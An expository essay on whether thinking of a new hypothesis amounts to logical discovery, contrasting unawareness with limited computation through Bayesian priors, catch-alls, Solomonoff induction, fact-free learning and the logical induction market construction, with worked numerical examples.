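# Is thinking of a new hypothesis a kind of logical discovery? Unawareness and limited computation

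## Not having thought of a hypothesis and not having worked it out

Unawareness is having no attitude at all towards a proposition because one has not conceived of it. Someone who is uncertain whether it will rain, by contrast, can think of rain but does not know whether it will come. A physicist in 1850 was not uncertain about general relativity in this way, because nobody had thought of the theory. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) describes an event of which an agent is unaware as not even "present to mind", a phrase from the older economic literature. Awareness growth occurs when a person conceives of a proposition, act or outcome for the first time.

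People also lack answers because they have not worked them out. A child who knows the rules of multiplication may not know what 17 times 23 is. Some theorists hold that failing to think of a hypothesis is fundamentally the same as failing to work out that product, and that thinking of something new means getting further with a calculation. Others think no calculation could produce a new hypothesis. The disagreement bears on the practical question of how probable a hypothesis should be for someone who has only just thought of it.

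### Priors, state spaces and conditionalisation

Suppose a woman's winter electricity bill is higher than last year's. She thinks of three explanations and assumes that exactly one is true: the price per unit went up, the heating ran for longer, or the company misread the meter. These make up her state space, the set of possibilities her reasoning covers. Her prior is the set of probabilities she assigns to them, or ought to assign, before considering any evidence. Suppose these are 0.3 for the price, 0.5 for the heating and 0.2 for the meter.

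Bayesianism, the standard theory of rational belief, places two demands on such numbers, which Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn’t thought of that*, sets out in full. At any one time they must obey the axioms of probability: no probability is negative, the whole space has probability 1, and where two claims exclude each other the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of theirs. Over time they must change by conditionalisation. An agent who learns E for certain, and nothing else, should move to a new probability P′ for every claim A:

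P′(A) = P(A and E) / P(E), where P(E) is greater than 0.

Suppose a letter from the company shows that the price has not changed. The probability of the price hypothesis falls to 0. Dividing the other two probabilities by 0.7, their sum, raises them to about 0.71 and 0.29 and keeps their ratio the same.

Now a friend remarks that televisions and chargers draw current even when they are switched off. The woman had never thought of this, and she cannot use conditionalisation to add it to her hypotheses. The formula requires an old probability for A, and she has none for this A. Nor can she give the new hypothesis whatever probability is left over, because the probabilities of her three explanations already add up to 1. She would have to give it 0, and no evidence E could raise that, because "A and E" can never be more probable than A alone, so the top line of the formula would always be 0.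 Romanovskiy points out that a physicist in the woman's position would have to give general relativity probability 0 on first hearing of it, and that no later observation could raise the figure.

Conditionalisation is a conservative rule. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson describe its spirit roughly as holding fixed whatever is not directly affected by what one learns. But the rule specifies exactly how to do this only when one learns that a proposition one had already entertained is true. One common repair is to reserve some probability for a catch-all, the proposition that none of the hypotheses formulated so far is true. This leaves room for a new hypothesis but does not determine how much of the reserved probability it should receive.

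### Three ways of not knowing

The same bill can illustrate three conditions that are easy to run together.

Before the letter came, the woman was unsure whether the price had risen. She understood the claim and gave it a probability, but she lacked information.

She also does not know whether she used more units this winter than last, but here she has all the information she needs. The answer follows from the four meter readings on her table by two subtractions and a comparison, which she has not yet done.

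The idle television is different because she had not thought of it at all. She neither doubted it nor had put off a calculation about it. She had not given it probability 0 either, because that would have meant being certain of its denial, and she had no view of the denial. *Awareness* (Schipper 2014), a survey of the formal literature, treats this symmetry as characteristic of awareness. Someone who can think that a mould has antibiotic properties can also think that it does not, so a person is aware of both a claim and its negation or of neither. Knowledge lacks this symmetry, because a person who knows a claim does not also know its negation.

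A letter would resolve her uncertainty, arithmetic would answer the question about units, and she thought of the television only after a friend's remark. These different remedies do not prove that she had different kinds of ignorance. A friend could have done the subtraction for her, and she might have thought of the television on her own, since she knew that appliances use electricity and had seen the small red light that stays on at night. If enough thought about that light would have produced the hypothesis, perhaps she had only failed to finish a piece of reasoning.

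### Logical omniscience

The undone subtraction is as much a problem for the standard theory as the unconceived hypothesis. The theory idealises agents as logically omniscient, meaning that they know every logical consequence of what they know. Halpern and Rêgo, in *Interactive Unawareness Revisited*, credit the logician Jaakko Hintikka with first observing and naming the problem in 1962. In the usual model of knowledge, an agent knows a claim if it is true in every possible world she has not ruled out. If A is true in all those worlds and B follows from A, then B is also true in all of them, so she knows B, however long the proof. She also knows every tautology, because tautologies are true in every world. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, point out that this makes the model useless for reasoning about adversaries in computer security who cannot factor a large composite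 number, since a logically omniscient adversary could.

Probabilities bring the same difficulty with them, by a short derivation. Suppose that A implies B. The cases in which B is true then divide into those in which A is true as well and those in which it is not, and so

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A).

The last term cannot be negative, so B is at least as probable as A. A theorem of logic follows from every claim, including the claim that one of the states in the space is actual. That claim has probability 1, so every theorem also has probability 1, whether or not anyone has proved it. By the same reasoning, the woman who is certain of her four readings must be certain how much more electricity she used. The theory cannot describe someone who has the readings but has not yet subtracted.

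This strictness, which a mathematician halfway through a proof fails to meet, is odd given how lenient the axioms are elsewhere. They allow a person to be certain, on no evidence, that a coin will land heads. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of Bayesian decision theory, remarked in 1967 that the theory gives no grounds for criticising a superstitious or paranoid neighbour. Romanovskiy cites the same work as a classic statement of the problem of logical omniscience.

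### How one remedy came to serve two problems

The formal study of unawareness began as an attempt to deal with logical omniscience. In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985), the computer scientists Fagin and Halpern wanted logics that would suit people or machines with limited powers of reasoning. In one of those logics, an agent must be aware of a concept before having beliefs about it. Most later work draws on the construction in the full version of their paper, *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning* (1988). This construction keeps the possible worlds and defines implicit knowledge as whatever is true in all the worlds the agent considers possible. It then attaches to each state a list of the formulas the agent is aware of. Explicit knowledge is implicit knowledge that is also on the list. In these terms, the woman with the bill knows implicitly that she used more units,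 and she comes to know it explicitly when the formula is added to her list.

Fagin and Halpern allowed the list to be any set of formulas so that the model could capture limited resources. If awareness depended only on the basic propositions in a formula, an agent who understood each of them would be aware of every formula built from them, however long. Halpern and Rêgo give two ways of reading an entry: the agent is familiar with all the basic propositions in the formula, or she can compute its truth value within some time t. A formula can therefore be missing from the list because she lacks a concept or because she can't do the computation in time, depending on the reading.

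One device can model both, but this is only weak evidence that they are one phenomenon, because the device can represent nearly any pattern of knowledge. Halpern and Pucella review a result that for any finite set of formulas, there is a model of this kind in which the agent knows exactly those formulas, provided that the model may leave her with no world she considers possible. Representing both in this formalism therefore does not show that they have the same source.

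Conflating the readings also creates a problem that logicians are still working on. Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, object that the definition can count something as explicit knowledge when it should not, because awareness does not restrict the inferences made within implicit knowledge. Suppose that P and "if P then Q" are true in all the worlds an agent considers possible, but she has no concept of P. Q is then implicit knowledge. If she is aware of Q, then under the definition she knows it explicitly, even when she could infer it only from P, which she cannot think of. Kubono and Tojo's amendment makes the agent's ability to tell worlds apart depend on what she is aware of.

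Economists took up the subject in the 1990s with the narrower aim of modeling people who lack a conception of something but otherwise reason without error, such as Halpern and Rêgo's novice investor who has never heard of a price-earnings ratio. The assumption that isolates this case is that an agent is aware of a formula if and only if she is aware of every basic proposition in it. Fagin and Halpern had found this too restrictive, and Schipper, an economist, admits that it is "not completely innocent", since a person can grasp several thoughts one by one and still fail to connect them. At least one economic model, however, did limit the agent's ability to reason. Modica and Rustichini (1999) had found in earlier work that their agent would be aware of everything or of nothing unless they weakened the rules of inference, so they weakened them to get partial awareness.

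### Attending, conceiving and processing

In *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, Fritz and Lederman (2016) distinguish three senses of being aware of something: attending to it, having the conceptual resources to conceive of it, and being able to process it. They were answering a theorem that many had taken to show that ordinary state spaces cannot represent unawareness, and they found that the reply depended on which sense of awareness was meant.

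Fritz and Lederman's example of inattention is Inspector Gregory in the Sherlock Holmes story, to whom Holmes has to point out that the dog did nothing in the night-time. Gregory had all the concepts he needed and understood Holmes at once. Romanovskiy gives a more everyday example, a diner who considers Surinamese, Indonesian and Italian food but forgets the good Mexican restaurant near his home. Attention will not help someone who has no concept of a computer when a visitor asks whether personal computers are getting cheaper, because the thought is not available to them. For processing, Fritz and Lederman use an enormously complicated tautology built from "not", "and" and the sentence about the dog. Gregory has every concept in it but may still be unable to establish that it is true.

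Fritz and Lederman also argue that processing and conceiving obey different logical rules. An agent who processes a conjunction plausibly also processes each half, although Fagin and Halpern had already noticed that one can see that a very long sentence has the form "X and not X" without being able to process X. Fritz and Lederman argue that an agent can conceive of a conjunction without conceiving of each half. They assume that logically equivalent sentences express the same content, so "there is a sheep and there is no sheep" has the same content as "there is a black hole and there is no black hole", since both are contradictions. A person who has the concept of a sheep but not of a black hole can conceive of that content, but she cannot conceive of there being a black hole. On their account, processing relates an agent to sentences, while conceiving relates her to what sentences express.

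If this is right, it counts against treating a missing concept as an unfinished calculation, because calculation works on sentences, and the person without the concept of a black hole lacks a content. However, the argument depends heavily on the assumption about equivalent sentences. Fritz and Lederman note that all standard state-space modelling makes this assumption implicitly, and it also helps make the agents in those models logically omniscient. Anyone who wants to describe agents with unfinished calculations therefore has reason to distinguish contents more finely. The two contradictions then differ in content, and the argument fails.

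In *Beyond Uncertainty*, a book on decisions under limited awareness, Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into the decision before her without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. By this test, she is unaware of the forgotten restaurant, the unheard-of computer, and a hypothesis that a minute's thought would have produced. Steele and Stefánsson say that the line between lacking a concept and being absent-minded is far from sharp, and their examples support this. Nobody had the concept of an electron before the late nineteenth century, whereas the global greenhouse effect was, in their view, a new combination of concepts. In another example, based on an Australian episode of the 1920s, a conservationist considers releasing a moth to eat an invasive cactus and never asks whether the moth might eat native plants instead, though she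 could have asked this in words she already used every day.

### The question and three answers to it

Is never having conceived of a hypothesis, then, a case of not having worked something out?

On the fixed-prior view, thinking of a new hypothesis is a kind of logical discovery. A defined prior already gives the hypothesis a probability, and conceiving the hypothesis means computing that probability. Romanovskiy describes the agent this view suggests, which has probabilities for all propositions, including scientific theories that nobody has yet thought of. He objects that such an agent's awareness cannot grow. A defender can reply that real agents have computed only part of the prior, so a hypothesis can be new to them even though the prior already includes it. Logical induction, in which programs trade logical sentences on a market, is the most fully developed model of an agent in this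 position.

On the growing-space view, awareness growth adds possibilities to the agent's space, so it is not inference within the space the agent already had. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* takes this view. It treats an agent that revises its prior after awareness growth as specifying a new prior over a larger set of propositions, rather than conditionalising the old one.

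An intermediate view is that there are several kinds of unawareness, and that whether thinking of a new hypothesis counts as logical discovery depends on the kind. It seems the conservationist could have worked out what she missed from what she already had, but this is not obviously true of people who had not yet thought of the electron.

Consider the woman with the electricity bill. If the fixed-prior view is correct, the hypothesis about the idle television already had a probability before her friend spoke. She had failed to compute it, and she should now try to find out what it was. If the growing-space view is correct, the hypothesis had no probability before then, and she needs a rule other than conditionalisation to assign one.

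## The view that conceiving a hypothesis is working out an existing prior

On the fixed-prior view, a rule gave the hypothesis about the idle television a probability before the woman's friend mentioned it, and so before she had thought about it. The rules of multiplication determine that 17 times 23 is 391, along with infinitely many other products, whether or not anyone calculates them. A short rule could determine the probabilities of infinitely many hypotheses in the same way, including ones that the person who reasons by it has never considered.

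Stated exactly, the view starts from a class of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to any data that might come in. A rule assigns every hypothesis H in the class a weight w(H) greater than 0, and the weights add up to at most 1. At any moment the agent has worked out the weights of only some hypotheses. Call this set A. After data x, she gives each H in A the probability

P(H given x) = w(H) × H(x) / (the sum of w(G) × G(x) over every G in A),

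where H(x) is the probability of x if H is true. Thinking adds hypotheses to A but leaves the class and the weights as they were.

In *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, Ben West (2026) proposes modeling unawareness in a similar way. He argues that a person may know all the relevant facts but not have had time to work their full implications into her estimates. He concludes that she can estimate how much unawareness remains and keep deliberating until it is small enough.

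### Solomonoff's mixture over programs

The clearest rule of this kind goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1964. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives a modern version. The task is to predict the next symbol of a sequence, such as a string of 0s and 1s, from the symbols so far. Each hypothesis is, roughly, a program that computes how probable every possible sequence is. Its complexity K(H) is the length in bits of the shortest program for it on some chosen universal machine, a computer that can run any program. Its prior weight is

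w(H) = 2^(−K(H)).

A hypothesis that needs ten bits has weight 1/1024, and each further bit halves the weight. The probability of a sequence is the weighted sum of the probabilities that the hypotheses give it, and this sum is called the mixture. Hutter also describes the mixture as equivalent to the chance that the universal machine would print the sequence if fed random bits as its program.

The mixture gives every computable hypothesis a positive prior probability, including those nobody has thought of yet. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) counts this as a main advantage. More familiar priors can give a hypothesis probability 0. Hutter's example is the hypothesis that all ravens are black. If a statistician spreads her prior evenly over every possible proportion of black ravens from 0 to 1, the single value 1 has probability 0, and observing black ravens can never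 raise it. The mixture gives that value a positive weight because a short program can specify it.

The weights also limit the mixture's prediction errors. Suppose the true hypothesis has weight w and determines every symbol. At each step, the probability that the mixture gives to the actual next symbol may fall short of 1. Hutter shows that these shortfalls, added up over the whole infinite sequence, never exceed ln(1/w), which is about 2.1 for a weight of 1/8. He also argues that no other prior computable by a short program can improve on guarantees of this kind by more than a constant. The weights are therefore more than an arbitrary way of making the total come to 1.

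The drawback is that nobody can compute these weights, because no program finds K(H) for every H. One can only approximate K(H) from above, by running more programs and sometimes finding a shorter one for H. An agent who has found a three-bit program for a hypothesis knows that its weight is at least 1/8, but she may have to raise that bound later. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that no scientist or AI system could use such a prior to make predictions, while *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* maintains that it can still guide practical methods. The fixed-prior view is compatible with this limit if it claims only that the weights exist and that thinking brings an agent closer to them.

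### A hypothesis that arrives late

A small example shows what happens when an agent thinks of a hypothesis after seeing the data. She has seen the eight symbols 10101010 and has considered two hypotheses, that a fair coin produced them and that each symbol is a 1 with probability 3/4. The rule gives the fair coin a prior weight of 1/2 and the biased coin 1/4. It also gives 1/8 to a hypothesis she has not thought of, strict alternation starting with 1. Real programs would be longer than these weights imply, but simple fractions keep the arithmetic easy.

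The probability of the data under the fair coin is (1/2)^8, or 1/256. The biased coin has a 3/4 chance of producing each of the four 1s and a 1/4 chance of producing each of the four 0s, so the probability of the data under it is (3/16)^4, or about 1/809. The agent multiplies these probabilities by the weights and divides by the total, which gives about 86.3% for the fair coin and 13.7% for the biased coin. It then assigns a probability of about 53% to the next symbol being a 1.

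Then she notices that the symbols alternate. The alternation hypothesis gives these eight symbols probability 1, so its product is 1/8, about 55 times the sum of the other two.

| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Probability of 10101010 | Before alternation is considered | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1/2 | 1/256 | 86.3% | 1.53% |
| 1 with probability 3/4 | 1/4 | about 1/809 | 13.7% | 0.24% |
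| Strict alternation from 1 | 1/8 | 1 | – | 98.2% |

She now expects a 1 next with a probability of about 99%, although she has seen no new symbol.

An agent who had considered all three hypotheses from the start would have reached the same result by ordinary conditionalisation, because the formula multiplies the same weights by the same probabilities in either case. If we leave aside the rest of the class, the probability of alternation would have started at 1/7, or about 14%, and risen to 22% after the first symbol, 42% after two, 76% after four and 98.2% after eight.

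The fair coin was about 6.3 times as probable as the biased coin before the agent thought of alternation, and it still is. Both lost most of their probability, but their ratio stayed at 512 to 81 because she divided both products by the same larger total. Reverse Bayesianism, a rule from economics, requires the probability ratios between old hypotheses to stay the same whenever an agent's awareness grows.

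Philosophers of science call a version of this situation the problem of old evidence, which is whether data can support a theory that someone invents only after seeing them. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) adds the questions of how a Bayesian should introduce a late hypothesis and what prior to give it. On the fixed-prior view, the prior is the weight the rule assigned all along, and the hypothesis gets full credit for the data. An agent who denied it that credit would end up with different probabilities. *Don't choose theories* (2017) defends this answer as a norm, on the grounds that the order in which people create theories should not matter. A scientist with a new theory must therefore redo all her earlier calculations with the theory included. Old evidence is a problem only for limited beings, who did not consider every theory from the beginning.

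The example also exposes two weak points. One is that the weights depend on the choice of universal machine. Switching machines changes K by at most a constant, which Hutter expects to be of reasonable size for natural machines, but even ten bits matter here. If alternation took ten more bits on another machine and the coins took the same number as before, the weight of alternation would fall from 1/8 to 1/8192. After eight symbols its probability would be about 5% instead of 98.2%, and after sixteen symbols of the same pattern it would be about 94%. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* grants that different versions of the prior converge as data accumulate. But people often think of a hypothesis when they have little data, and in that case the probability it already had depends on the choice of machine, which nobody has specified.

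The other weak point is that the agent who still assigns 86.3% to the fair coin cannot tell from her calculation that she has missed the hypothesis that matters most. According to *Don't choose theories*, there is no known way to estimate the error in predictions from a partly computed Solomonoff mixture. West's hope of deliberating until little unawareness remains therefore needs a further assumption about which hypotheses an agent thinks of first. An agent who thought of simple and successful hypotheses early could stop early, but she cannot tell from the weights alone whether she has done so.

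### Surprise without new facts

Most people would see the pattern in 10101010 at a glance, but with more data and more candidate patterns, they can overlook one for years. *Fact-Free Learning* (Aragones, Gilboa and colleagues, 2005) studies how people are surprised by regularities in information they already hold. In its opening dialogue, Ann fears that Russia might start a war against a Western country, and Bob asks her for examples of wars between two democracies. She suggests England and the United States in 1812, he rules out colonial wars, and she concedes that Russia may be less dangerous than she thought. Bob changes her view without telling her about any war she didn't already know of. Another example is the wheeled suitcase. Everyone knew about wheels and suitcases, and the combination looked obvious once somebody had made it.

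Their model represents a person's knowledge as a table, with a row for each past case and a column for each attribute. She wants to predict one attribute from some of the others by linear regression, which fits it as a weighted sum of the columns she picks. R², a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the variation in the attribute that those columns account for. She wants a high R² from few columns, so her problem is to decide, for a given number k and target r, whether any k of the columns reach an R² of at least r.

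Aragones and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete for every target above 0. Checking a proposed set of columns is easy, since it takes one regression. But no known method for finding such a set runs in time polynomial in the size of the input in the worst case, and the same is true of every other NP-complete problem. A fast method for any one of them would give fast methods for a large family of problems that researchers have studied for years.

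The proof converts a known hard problem, exact cover, into regression. Exact cover is the problem of deciding whether some of the subsets on a given list together contain every element of a set exactly once. For each subset, the proof builds one column for picking it and another for leaving it out. It sets the numbers so that a selection of columns of the permitted size reaches the target R² only if the subsets it picks form an exact cover. A companion theorem gives the same result for adjusted R², which penalises extra columns, so the difficulty does not depend on fixing k in advance.

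Trying every possibility is infeasible even for modest-sized problems. There are about 7 × 10^15 ways to choose 13 columns out of 100, and a computer running ten million regressions a second would take more than 22 years to try them all.

This result supports an important part of the fixed-prior view. Whether some set of 13 columns reaches the target is a fact about the table, even if nobody has found such a set, and a person can miss it without being lazy or irrational. Checking a set is also easier than finding one, which explains why a new idea may look obvious in hindsight. The result concerns the worst case, although Aragones and colleagues report that NP-complete problems do not tend to be easy on average either. They leave open whether a fast method could find sets nearly as good as the best.

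The result has much less to do with conceiving a theory, because every candidate in it is a combination of columns that the table already contains. It fits an econometrician who knows all her variables and misses a combination, but not Ann, who had never thought of sorting wars by type of regime and so, in the model's terms, lacked a column. Aragones and colleagues draw the same distinction. They name unawareness alongside computational complexity as a source of fact-free learning, and they say that their model does not capture how people develop causal theories. They also admit that finding a suitable way to encode past cases is part of the difficulty, though their model takes the encoding as given.

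A defender of the fixed-prior view could answer that a longer search would produce the missing column. Some program computes "type of regime" from things Ann remembers about each country, and a search through all programs would eventually reach it. That may be true, but the theorem does not show it, and Ann had not begun any such search. Aragones and colleagues mention models in which she assigns some probability to the democratic-peace rule before she checks it and treats the result as new information. Such a model suits someone who has wondered about the rule. Applying it to Ann assumes that she had a probability for a claim she had never thought of, which is the point in dispute.

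### The complaint against catch-alls

Solomonoff's rule covers its whole class of hypotheses in advance. A Bayesian without such a rule needs another way to include possibilities she has not thought of. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that orthodox Bayesianism already has one. She defines orthodoxy as the view that degrees of belief obey the probability axioms and change by conditionalisation, and that the whole space of possibilities represents what is necessary. She allows several readings of "necessary", such as logically necessary or knowable by reason alone. On every reading, the space includes more than the options a person has in mind, and it doesn't change when she has a new idea.

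Her example is a wrapped book. The recipient thinks it may be a novel or a collection of poems and has never heard of short stories. If the recipient then learns that poems can be in prose or in verse, she can split "poems" into two parts. If it occurs to her that books come in hardback and paperback, she can split every possibility she has. Philosophers agree on how to treat these cases. Short stories are harder to treat, because a book of them is neither a novel nor a collection of poems. If the space cannot grow, it must already have contained a region outside both, the catch-all "something else".

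Many philosophers have taken this as a reason to give up orthodoxy, because they see no principled way to decide how probable a catch-all is. Wesley Salmon (1990), whom de Canson quotes, wrote of its "utter intractability". Physicists in the 1890s could compare how well two classical theories fitted the observations, but they could not do this for "some theory that nobody has formulated", since they did not know what it would predict. Salmon and others, such as Richard Bradley (2017), therefore limit the space to the hypotheses under consideration. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) suggest giving the catch-all an indefinite probability, or no probability at all. Romanovskiy prefers their indefinite catch-all, and he argues against giving a catch-all either a prior or a likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true. He also rejects the arguments for always including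 a catch-all.

De Canson replies that one can know a good deal about a proposition without being able to state its content. If the friend who gave the book loves experimental literature, "something else" may well be more probable than a novel or poems. A physicist who has read Henri Poincaré on abandoned theories may have good reason to expect that today's theories are false too and that nobody has formulated the true one.

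She also doubts that anyone can say what makes a catch-all unintelligible. The recipient cannot list every book that is neither a novel nor a collection of poems, but the same is true of novels. The recipient would recognise a "something else" book on seeing one, and can give an example by pointing to the nearest one. People also entertain many ordinary hypotheses that they do not understand. A lay person may hear from a physicist that supersymmetry and quantum gravity are the two candidates for a fundamental theory, and understand neither any better than "some other theory".

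Propositions other than catch-alls can also have probabilities that are hard to determine. For example, someone who has never talked to her friend about books may have no idea whether a novel or a collection of poems is more likely. A ban on every proposition whose relation to the evidence is unclear would rule out much of the reasoning that Bayesians want to describe.

This reply defeats the claim that nobody can ever have grounds for a catch-all's probability, but it is weaker against the more specific worry about likelihoods. Poincaré's history may justify a high probability for "some other theory". To conditionalise on next week's measurement, though, the physicist would also need to know how probable that measurement would be if some other theory were true, and she cannot get that from the history.

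On the fixed-prior view the number exists, and the coin example shows where it comes from. Before the agent thinks of alternation, her two hypotheses have 3/4 of the prior weight. Suppose the rest of the class shares the remaining 1/4. Alternation has half of this and gives the data probability 1, so the data have a probability of at least 1/2 on the catch-all, compared with 1/256 on the fair coin. After eight symbols, the rule therefore gives the catch-all a probability of 98.2% or more. The agent cannot do this calculation, because nearly all of the answer comes from a hypothesis she lacks. Salmon is right about her predicament, but a defender of the fixed-prior view would attribute it to unfinished computation and deny that the catch-all has no probability.

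### What de Canson shares with the fixed-prior view

De Canson argues that the catch-all follows directly from orthodoxy, whether or not anyone's awareness ever grows, though critics usually treat it as a device that orthodoxy needs to prepare for such growth. The probability axioms require that an agent who has a degree of belief in a proposition also has one in its negation. "The book is a novel or a collection of poems" is not a necessary truth, so its negation, which is the catch-all, is possible. It has the same standing as "it will not rain" has for someone who thinks it may rain.

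The argument depends on what the whole space represents. If it represents only the options under consideration, then "novel or poems" covers the whole space, and its negation is the impossible proposition, which has probability 0. The axioms are then satisfied without a catch-all. A catch-all is required only on the orthodox reading, where the whole space represents what is necessary, and the critics who limit the space have already given up that reading.

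For those who accept it, awareness growth always has the same form. The recipient splits "something else" into "short stories" and a smaller "something else", just as she split "poems" into prose and verse. De Canson calls this the refinement view. The agent can still make every distinction she could make before, and she can now make a new one. De Canson notes that even Steele and Stefánsson, who model some awareness growth by replacing the whole space, have called this treatment "far more elegant" than their own.

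De Canson agrees with the fixed-prior view that the space does not grow and that a new hypothesis falls within something that already had a probability, but she does not say that the new hypothesis had a probability of its own. If the recipient gives 0.5 to a novel, 0.3 to poems and 0.2 to something else, and keeps her other probabilities when she hears of short stories, the axioms require only that short stories and the remaining possibilities add up to 0.2. The recipient may give short stories 0.19 or 0.02, and de Canson offers no rule for the division. On the fixed-prior view, only one division is correct, and the recipient has to find it. De Canson's argument therefore removes the objection that a fixed space would need illegitimate propositions, but it does not supply the prior that the fixed-prior view requires.

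De Canson comes closest to this view in the last case she discusses. In it, someone is convinced that every possible book is either a novel or a collection of poems. This person has no "something else" to split, so refinement cannot describe how they come to think of short stories. De Canson answers that they have mistaken a contingent claim for a necessary one. In her view, this is the old problem of logical omniscience, and awareness growth adds nothing to it. She does not extend the diagnosis to ordinary cases, in which people make no such mistake and have simply not articulated some of the alternatives. She also takes no position on whether the problem of logical omniscience is a reason to abandon orthodoxy.

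## How logical induction takes in new hypotheses

Solomonoff's rule gives every computable hypothesis a weight, but no program can compute those weights. The fixed-prior view would be easier to believe if someone could describe a procedure that starts with a few hypotheses, adds more as it runs, and still provably does well. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes such a procedure for a reasoner who is uncertain about mathematics. The procedure treats her probabilities as market prices and lets more and more computer programs trade at those prices.

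### Shares in sentences

Each share in the market is tied to a sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. The share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner prices a sentence at 60 cents on day n, she gives it a probability of 0.6 on that day and will buy or sell shares in it at that price.

The reasoner learns which sentences are true from a deductive process, which releases a finite list of theorems each day and never withdraws one. In the paper's standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem that can be proved in at most n characters from Peano arithmetic, a common set of axioms for the whole numbers. Every theorem appears eventually, but a theorem with a long proof appears late, and the reasoner has to assign it a sensible probability in the meantime. Some sentences never appear, and neither do their negations,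 because the axioms do not settle them.

Each day's list rules out some ways of assigning "true" and "false" to the sentences. An assignment is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence on that day's list true and obeys the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not". If the list contains only "A or B", three of the four assignments to A and B are plausible. The plausible assignments determine what a portfolio might be worth. Someone who bought a share in A for 60 cents gains 40 cents under the assignments that make A true and loses 60 cents under the others.

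### Traders

A trader is a program that produces a strategy for each day, and the strategy turns the history of prices, including that day's, into purchases and sales. The program has to be efficient, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, so it can compute for longer on later days.

A trader can make money without having a view on whether a sentence is true. Suppose a share in the sentence costs 40 cents and a share in its double negation costs 50 cents. Both shares will be worth the same in the end, so a trader that buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one gains 10 cents on every pair. In Solomonoff's mixture, however, every hypothesis has to predict all the data. Garrabrant and colleagues regard this difference as one of the main reasons their method works, since each trader can contribute a single small piece of reasoning.

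Strategies must respond continuously to prices. Without this rule, a trader could exploit the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents", which is true and worth $1 at any price below 50 cents, and false and worth nothing at any other price. The trader would profit at every price by buying below 50 cents and selling otherwise. A continuous strategy cannot jump from buying to selling, so between a price at which it buys and a price at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither.

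### Exploitation and the criterion

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has spent $4.50 before then, which is the most it can ever lose. From day 10 on, every share it holds is certain to be worth $1, so it gains 50 cents a day without end.

A trader exploits the market if the possible values of its holdings, minus what it paid for them, have a lower bound but no upper bound. These values cover every day and every assignment plausible on that day. A gambler who doubles his stake after every loss does not meet this definition, because his possible losses have no limit.

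A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose it buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for $5 in all, and "A or B" then appears on the list of theorems. Every plausible assignment now makes at least one of the two sentences true, so the shares are worth at least $10, even if the axioms settle neither A nor B.

A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues present the criterion as a weaker form of an old argument for the probability axioms. That argument says that an agent whose degrees of belief break the axioms will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. But a bookmaker who knows one theorem the agent does not know can also construct a Dutch book, so only a logically omniscient agent is completely safe. The logical induction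 criterion protects the reasoner only against efficient programs that could win without limit while risking a limited amount.

### Setting prices against one trader

The paper also gives an algorithm that satisfies the criterion. One component, the market maker, takes a single trading strategy and looks for prices at which that strategy cannot make money.

It does this with a rule for adjusting prices. Start from any prices, see how many shares of each sentence the strategy would buy, and set

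new price = old price + number of shares bought,

where a sale counts as a negative purchase, and any result below 0 or above 1 is moved back to 0 or 1. Because the strategy is continuous, so is this rule. A theorem of Brouwer's guarantees that a continuous rule of this kind, applied to finitely many prices between 0 and 1, leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the strategy does one of three things with each sentence: it leaves it alone, buys it at $1 or sells it at $0. None of these can earn anything.

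The prices that Brouwer's theorem guarantees may not be fractions that a computer can write down exactly, so the market maker searches through fractions until it finds prices at which day n's trade gains at most 2^(−n) dollars under any assignment. The gains over all days then total at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = $1.

When strategies disagree, the price is a compromise. Suppose that at a price of p dollars, one strategy buys 0.3 − p shares of a sentence and another buys 0.9 − p, where a negative number means selling. Their orders cancel at 60 cents. If the second strategy's orders count for only half as much, they cancel at 50 cents.

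### Budgets and the trading firm

The market maker handles one strategy at a time, but the criterion covers infinitely many traders, so the algorithm has to merge the traders into one strategy. It cannot simply add up their orders, because one trader's unlimited losses might offset another's profits.

A component called the budgeter prevents this. It takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, where b is a whole number. Each day it works out how far down the trader might be under each plausible assignment, and it shrinks the day's order so that the total loss cannot exceed b. Suppose the budget is $3 and the trader is already down $2 under some assignment. If a new order could lose another $4 under that assignment, the budgeter cuts the order to a quarter of its size. Winnings add to the funds, so if a trader with the same budget is up $5 under every plausible assignment, it can risk $8. If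 the trader's original orders, before any shrinking, would ever have left it down by b or more under an assignment plausible at the time, the budgeter stops its orders from the next day on.

A trader with a budget of b trades as it would without one if its losses never reach b. By definition, any trader that exploits a market has a limit on its losses. So for some b, it still exploits the market when given a budget of b.

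The third component, the trading firm, does the merging. It works from a list of all efficient traders, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. One can produce such a list mechanically by going through all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit, and counting a program as placing no order on any day when it exceeds its limit. Trader k places no orders before day k. From day k on, the firm runs a copy of it for every budget b = 1, 2, 3, ..., and multiplies the orders of each copy by the weight

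2^(−(k + b)).

The copy of trader 1 with a $1 budget has weight 1/4, and the copy of trader 3 with a $2 budget has weight 1/32. The copies of trader k have a total weight of 2^(−k). Although there are infinitely many copies, the firm can compute its order each day, because only n traders are active on day n and all copies of a trader with large enough budgets place the same order.

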